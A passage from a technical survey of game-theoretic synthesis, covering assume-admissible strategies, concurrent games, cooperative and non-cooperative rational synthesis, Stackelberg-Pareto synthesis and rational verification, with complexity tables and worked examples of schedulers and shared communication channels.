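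The system in the earlier example satisfies a weakened specification by moving into a dead end, where neither it nor the environment achieves its objective. Brenguier and colleagues show that this move is dominated, because letting the environment move instead leaves the system a chance of achieving its objective.

Their main example in 2015 was a scheduler that runs two tasks for a device driver. The driver and the scheduler take turns, and the scheduler can run only one task per turn. It must run task 1 on its first or second turn after a request, and task 2 on exactly its second turn. The driver must request both tasks infinitely often and must not repeat a request before the scheduler has run the task. The driver has no winning strategy because the scheduler could refuse to run anything, and the scheduler has none because the driver could request both tasks all the time.

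One Nash equilibrium follows a fixed script, and if anyone departs from it, both sides sabotage each other forever. Nobody would want this in an operating system. Assume-admissible synthesis finds something more sensible:

- A driver that repeats a request too early has thrown away its own goal, so this is dominated. The scheduler can rely on never seeing it.
- If both requests arrive together, the scheduler runs task 1 at its first turn and task 2 at its second. If only one arrives, it runs that task at its second turn. Under this rule two tasks are never due at the same turn, so the scheduler always meets its specification.
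- Missing a deadline is dominated for the scheduler. The driver can therefore rely on getting its tasks run, and wins by making a new request some time after each one.

These rules leave many details open, such as how long the driver pauses between requests. The details do not matter because the solutions form a rectangular set, meaning that any combination of suitable strategies, one for each player, is again a solution. Designers can therefore describe the solutions as one set of strategies per player, and two teams can each choose from their own set without talking to each other. Nash equilibria lack this property, as C and its mirror image show, and so do the solutions of assume-guarantee synthesis and of most versions of rational synthesis.

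All players win in every solution, because each σ_i is admissible and wins against all admissible strategies of the other players. Every solution is therefore a Nash equilibrium. If some players switch to other admissible strategies, those who keep theirs still win.

Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur compute a solution by solving one zero-sum game per player, in which that player's goal is to play admissibly and to win whenever the others also play admissibly. Deciding whether a solution exists is PSPACE-complete for Muller objectives and P-complete for Büchi objectives.

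One round of elimination is sometimes not enough. Kicking the fence is still admissible for Ben after the first round, so Ann has no strategy that wins against all his admissible strategies. The method therefore finds no solution, although two rounds were enough to predict that both would win.

### Simultaneous moves

The 2015 paper treats only turn-based games. Basset and colleagues extended the approach to concurrent games with omega-regular objectives. Admissible strategies still exist in these games, and an algorithm can decide whether a player has one that wins against all admissible strategies of the other players. The extension involves two complications.

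In turn-based games, a strategy is admissible if it guarantees a win whenever possible and never makes winning impossible unnecessarily. These conditions are not sufficient when players move simultaneously. Suppose a door opens only if player 1 pushes while player 2 pulls, and player 1 wins once it is open. Player 1 can still win after waiting one round before pushing, but pushing from the first round dominates waiting because it also wins if player 2 pulls only in that round, and does no worse otherwise.

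The other complication is that the states do not show which moves the players made, but whether a losing player did enough to let the others help her depends on her moves. The algorithm therefore stores the latest joint move in the state but hides it from the players, which turns the problem into a game with imperfect information.

The channel game has no solution, because always sending is admissible for device 2 and device 1 cannot deliver any message against that strategy. The schedule in C would work for both devices, but neither has any reason, from admissibility alone, to expect the other to follow it.

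Admissible strategies also need not be stable. If both devices send in odd rounds and wait in even ones, their strategies are admissible but do not form a Nash equilibrium. Each strategy is admissible because it is a reasonable choice against some other opponent. That opponent can be very strange, such as a device that jams the channel forever because its partner once stayed silent. A designer who has reason to think such devices unlikely cannot take this into account when using admissibility.

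Basset and colleagues also compare randomised strategies by the opponents against which they win with probability 1. By this standard, tossing a coin in every round is dominated, even though a device that does so could share the channel with almost any sensible partner. Sending in the first round and tossing coins afterwards wins whenever tossing from the start does. It also wins against a device that waits in the first round, then keeps waiting if s1 follows and sends forever otherwise. The same argument applies to every later toss, so only pure strategies are admissible.

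No pure strategy for device 1 does as well as tossing coins against every opponent. Given a pure strategy, let device 2 make the move that strategy prescribes for device 1 in every round while the game stays in s0, and wait forever once it leaves. Under the pure strategy, the game never leaves s0. If device 1 tosses coins instead, it soon makes a different move from device 2 and then delivers forever. This contradicts a theorem of Basset and colleagues, which states that for every strategy there is an admissible strategy that wins whenever the original does. The theorem holds for pure strategies, but a device that replaces its coin tosses with any admissible strategy loses to some opponent that it would have beaten.

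## Solutions in which one player commits first

Often a designer controls only one of the players. For example, the makers of a self-driving car write its program, while the other drivers follow their own goals. The designer then needs to choose a strategy σ_0 for her own player, the system, and predict how the other players will react once they know it, rather than find a whole strategy profile that everybody accepts.

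The prediction usually uses the equilibrium condition from rational synthesis. A profile (σ_0, σ_1, …, σ_n) is a 0-fixed Nash equilibrium if none of players 1 to n gains by deviating alone.

Economists call such games Stackelberg games, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in the 1930s described a market in which one firm, the leader, chooses how much to produce before its rival, the follower, responds. In a game on a graph, the leader commits to a complete strategy but need not move first. For example, in the house sale in which Alice cannot cancel, Bob can commit to paying once he has the house. Alice's only best response is then to transfer it, and both win. No secure equilibrium of this game achieves that. Alice gains nothing by committing. If she commits to the transfer, Bob wins whether or not he pays, and if she commits to keeping the house, she loses.

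### What the others will do

The original form of rational synthesis lets the designer propose strategies to the other players too, and assumes that they accept any proposal from which none of them gains by deviating. Kupferman and colleagues object that a player may prefer another strategy that is just as good for her. They therefore added a second version:

- **Cooperative rational synthesis:** is there a 0-fixed Nash equilibrium in which the system wins?
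- **Non-cooperative rational synthesis:** is there a strategy σ_0 such that the system wins in every 0-fixed Nash equilibrium that contains σ_0?

If device 1 is the system in the channel game, device 2 is the only follower, so a 0-fixed equilibrium means that device 2 plays a best response.

| Device 1 commits to | Best responses of device 2 | Possible payoff vectors |
|---|---|---|
| its strategy in D | keep to the schedule | (1, 1) |
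| its strategy in C | anything that delivers for ever, such as keeping to the schedule or always sending | (1, 1), (0, 1) |
| always sending | every strategy | (1, 0), (0, 0) |

All three strategies solve the cooperative problem, but only the one in D solves the non-cooperative problem. Against the strategy in D, device 2 can deliver forever by keeping to the schedule, and any departure from the schedule ends its deliveries. Against the one in C, device 2 can always send, spoiling every message from device 1 while still delivering its own in every even round. If device 1 always sends, device 2 loses whatever it does, so it has no reason to avoid colliding forever.

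The same reasoning applies to every game with one follower and win-or-lose goals. If σ_0 leaves the follower some way to win, her best responses are those that win, so the system must also win every play that she wins. That is, σ_0 must be a retaliating strategy. If σ_0 leaves her no way to win, every response is a best response, and the system must win against all of them. The milder rule from the section on secure equilibria, "send until you have delivered, then wait until the other has", is also retaliating, so it meets the requirement too.

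The difference for device 2 is that it knows σ_0. The assume-admissible rule finds no solution in the channel game because a device that does not know its partner's strategy may sensibly always send.

### Several followers

In the channel game with three devices, the non-cooperative problem has no solution. If devices 2 and 3 both always send, neither can deliver by changing its strategy alone, because the other blocks it. This is therefore a 0-fixed equilibrium whatever device 1 does, and device 1 never delivers in it. The problem still has no solution if only subgame-perfect responses count, because devices 2 and 3 always sending remains an equilibrium after every history.

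Kupferman and Shenwald's *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis* combines the two versions by dividing the players into three kinds. The designer fixes the strategies of the controllable players, proposes strategies to the cooperative ones, and can do neither for the rest. The controllable players must win in every equilibrium that contains the fixed and proposed strategies.

Suppose device 2's manufacturer accepts the standard and device 3's does not. Devices 1 and 2 take turns with device 3, and both send forever after any wrong state. Device 3 can then deliver forever only by keeping to the schedule, so one cooperative partner is enough for all three to win in every equilibrium. The framework also covers a hostile player, whose goal is that the system fails.

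In economics, the price of stability compares the best possible total payoff with the total in the best equilibrium, and the price of anarchy compares it with the total in the worst one. In *Synthesis of Controllable Nash Equilibria in Quantitative Objective Games*, Almagor, Kupferman and Perelli match cooperative synthesis with the price of stability and non-cooperative synthesis with the price of anarchy, and show that both prices can be arbitrarily high.

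In a story version of one of their games, a caretaker wins if he switches off the power or if all the musicians play, and each musician wins if she plays while the power is on. If everybody plays with the power on, everybody wins. But there is also an equilibrium in which the caretaker switches off the power, nobody plays, and only he wins. If his success counts 0.01 and the musicians share the other 0.99, the total falls from 1 in the first equilibrium to 0.01 in the second.

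### Finding a strategy

A system that wins has no reason to deviate, so a 0-fixed equilibrium in which it wins is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The cooperative problem is therefore the constrained existence problem with one required winner, so the two have the same complexity.

The non-cooperative problem needs a new algorithm, since one bad equilibrium is enough to disqualify σ_0. Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard (2017), in *The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games*, turn it into a game between Eve, who plays for the system, and Adam, who looks for an equilibrium in which the system loses. In each round:

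1. Eve chooses the system's action.
2. Adam chooses actions for all the other players.
3. Eve may point out that some of these players could do better with another action.
4. Adam either stands by his choice or lets the game continue with such a deviation.

If Adam follows a deviation that Eve has pointed out, she must ensure that the deviator wins. If he keeps his choice and the player who could have deviated loses the play, she can dismiss the play as not an equilibrium. Otherwise, the system must win. The positions record which players have deviated and which have passed up a deviation. The number of possible records is exponential in the number of players, but constant if that number is fixed.

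| Objective | Cooperative | Non-cooperative | Non-cooperative, fixed number of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | in P | PSPACE-complete | in P |
| Reachability, safety, co-Büchi | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | in P |
| Parity, turn-based games | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME | NP-hard and coNP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Muller | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME |
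| LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The bound in the last row took some time to settle. Kupferman and colleagues first reported 2EXPTIME for the non-cooperative problem, using strategy logic. Almagor and colleagues found that the calculation had missed one alternation between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy", and counting it raised the bound to 3EXPTIME. Kupferman and Shenwald then used a different method to prove a 2EXPTIME upper bound, which matches the lower bound.

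One method represents a strategy as an infinite tree with a branch for every history and an action at every node, and builds an automaton that accepts exactly the trees that represent solutions. In a turn-based game, the system's strategy σ_0 is a solution if every play it allows either satisfies the system's goal or passes a point at which a player who loses that play could have switched to a winning strategy. Extra labels on the tree mark these points and strategies, and the automaton checks them.

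In a concurrent game, several joint moves can lead to the same next state, and the player who can profit by deviating may differ from one joint move to another. The labels must therefore list a deviator for every joint move. There are exponentially many such lists, so Kupferman and Shenwald spread each one over a sequence of nodes to keep the automaton's alphabet small.

Their analysis also shows that the cooperative problem can be solved in time doubly exponential in the followers' goals but only exponential in the system's goal. The system's goal has to hold on only one play, which a nondeterministic automaton can check, whereas the strategy profile must withstand every deviation by a losing follower. In this respect, cooperative synthesis is easier than synthesis against an adversary. The non-cooperative problem takes time doubly exponential in every goal, even in turn-based games with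 one follower.

Strategy logic can also express the non-cooperative problem with subgame-perfect responses, which gives a triply exponential-time algorithm for LTL goals. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives* (Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) gives a faster algorithm for turn-based games, based on a game with two Provers and a Challenger. Prover 1 plays σ_0. Challenger proposes moves for the followers and announces who will win. Prover 2 can make a follower deviate, and Challenger must then announce new winners.

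Prover 1 must see only the states and moves of the original game, not these exchanges. Otherwise he could adapt σ_0 to the argument between the other two players, and σ_0 would no longer be a fixed strategy. Three-player games with hidden information are undecidable in general, but this one reduces to a two-player parity game.

For parity goals, the resulting algorithm takes time doubly exponential in the number of players, or exponential time if that number is fixed. For reachability goals with a fixed number of players, it takes polynomial time. The known lower bound for parity goals is PSPACE, so the exact complexity is open.

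The problem becomes much harder when every player wants to minimize the cost of reaching a target, as in *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin, 2024). The non-cooperative problem under Nash responses is then NP-complete with one follower and EXPTIME-hard with two, and it is not known whether the two-follower case is decidable.

### One agent with several goals

Nash responses assume that the followers do not cooperate. If a single company owns several of them, or if they can negotiate, treating them as one agent with several goals is more natural.

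Bruyère, Fievet and colleagues (2022), in *Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis (Extended Version)*, give the agent a payoff vector with one entry per goal. Once the system has announced its strategy σ_0, a play that σ_0 allows is Pareto-optimal if no other such play meets all the same goals and at least one more. The agent may choose any Pareto-optimal play, and σ_0 is a solution if the system wins on all of them.

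If responses must be Pareto-optimal, device 1 can win the channel game with three devices. Suppose one company owns devices 2 and 3, and device 1 commits to taking turns with them but sending forever after any state that breaks the schedule. The company meets both its goals by keeping to the schedule, and any departure makes it miss both, so its only Pareto-optimal payoff is (1, 1), and device 1 wins. Having devices 2 and 3 always send is a Nash response but not a Pareto-optimal one.

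Pareto-optimal responses can also be worse for the system than Nash responses. Suppose player 1 chooses between two exits. Only she and the system win at the first, and only player 2 wins at the second. In every Nash response player 1 takes the first exit. An agent that pursues both players' goals may take either, because both exits are Pareto-optimal.

Deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete for Büchi goals and NEXPTIME-complete for reachability, safety, parity, Rabin, Streett and Muller goals. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. For co-Büchi goals, the problem is known to be NP-hard and in NEXPTIME.

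The problem is hard because σ_0 must handle every Pareto-optimal payoff vector, and there can be up to 252 of these for an agent with 10 goals and 184,756 for one with 20. The algorithm's running time grows quickly with the number of goals, but only polynomially with the size of the graph when the number of goals and a few other parameters are fixed. This makes the algorithm more promising for an agent with three or four goals than the complexity class suggests.

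### Checking a strategy that already exists

A designer may already have a program and want to know whether it meets its specification against every rational response. Brice uses the example of a self-driving car to explain why the test should not cover every possible behaviour. If the designer had to allow for all other drivers conspiring to kill the passenger, the safest program would keep the car in the garage.

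Checking a committed strategy σ_0 is easier than synthesis because σ_0 is fixed. Brice and colleagues represent σ_0 as a finite machine and run it alongside the game, which leaves the system no choices. They then decide whether the property holds in every equilibrium of the remaining game among the followers, which is the A-Nash problem. Some authors call this problem "rational verification", while others use that name for checking a committed strategy. Each problem translates efficiently into the other.

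The machine for device 1's strategy in D has three states: "my turn", "your turn" and "retaliate". Once it reaches "retaliate", s2 never occurs again. Device 2 wins only on the play that never reaches "retaliate", and device 1 also wins on that play, so the strategy passes.

The machine may also leave some choices open, as a protocol does when programmers can implement it in different ways. Brice and colleagues then add a player called Demon, who makes these choices and has no interest in the result. The strategy passes only if none of Demon's choices leads to a bad equilibrium.

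In turn-based parity games, the check is coNP-complete for both Nash and subgame-perfect responses, since one equilibrium in which the system loses is enough to prove that the answer is no. The check is harder for Pareto-optimal responses, and with reachability goals it is Π₂ᴾ-complete. Π₂ᴾ is the class of questions of the form "for every x, is there a y?", where x is here a play on which the system loses and y is a play that the agent would prefer to x. If the machine leaves choices open, the check is PSPACE-complete.

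### When no response is rational

As with A-Nash, a system trivially passes the non-cooperative test if its strategy leaves the followers without an equilibrium. For example, a system whose objective is to keep a door shut could let two followers play matching pennies for the key. It would pass the test, although the winner always opens the door. Brice calls this the temptation of chaos.

Kupferman and Shenwald require at least one equilibrium to contain σ_0, which excludes the system's strategy in the door example. They add that players who keep switching to their current best responses may never reach an equilibrium, even when one exists.

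Brice repairs the definition differently, by requiring the system to win against every ε-equilibrium among the followers, where ε is the smallest number for which one exists. For subgame-perfect responses in turn-based games with long-run average rewards, this smallest ε always exists. An algorithm can find it by binary search, with one call to an NP oracle at each step, and then solve the problem with one more call. The problem is P^NP-complete.

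With win-or-lose goals and pure strategies, any ε-equilibrium with ε below 1 is already a Nash equilibrium. If there is no Nash equilibrium, the smallest ε for which an ε-equilibrium exists is therefore 1. Under this repair, every response then counts as rational, and the system must win against all of them. That seems the right result in the door example.

With numerical payoffs and unlimited memory, a leader can leave even a single follower without a best response. Suppose the leader commits to a strategy that gives her 1 − 1/k if she stops in round k, and 0 if she never stops. Whatever round she stops in, she would do better by stopping one round later.

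### When commitment is credible

A commitment influences the followers only if they know it and believe the leader cannot change it. A published standard in fixed firmware meets both conditions. If the manufacturer can update the firmware at any time, the second condition may not hold.

These definitions are lenient towards the system. A 0-fixed subgame-perfect equilibrium requires the followers' threats to be credible, but not those of σ_0. Under the finer payoffs from an earlier section, which reward a failing device for falling silent, device 1 would do better to stop retaliating in D if device 2 also kept sending. A device 2 that expects an update might therefore keep jamming the channel while it waits.

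Followers who do not know σ_0 may experiment. Against D, a single experiment permanently ends device 2's deliveries, and device 1 gets through only if device 2 then stops trying. The milder rule tolerates experiments, so it is the better commitment when some followers have not read the standard, as long as they are unlikely to break down.

The non-cooperative reading suits a designer who knows the followers' goals but nothing about how they will coordinate. It is too strong when it rejects a design because of an equilibrium that the followers could easily leave together, such as the one in which devices 2 and 3 always send. It also assumes that followers who cannot win will do whatever hurts the system most. If they care even slightly about something else, the result can change completely. Under the finer payoffs, device 1 solves the problem with two or three devices by always sending, because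 the others' best response is then to stay silent. This solution benefits only device 1, and the definition does not require its designer to prefer a fairer one.

Fisman and colleagues suggest a safeguard for designers who rely on the cooperative reading. In addition to the main goal, which the system must reach in the proposed equilibrium, the designer can specify a second formula that must hold whatever the other players do. For example, device 1 might rely on device 2's cooperation to deliver its messages but guarantee on its own that its transmitter never overheats.
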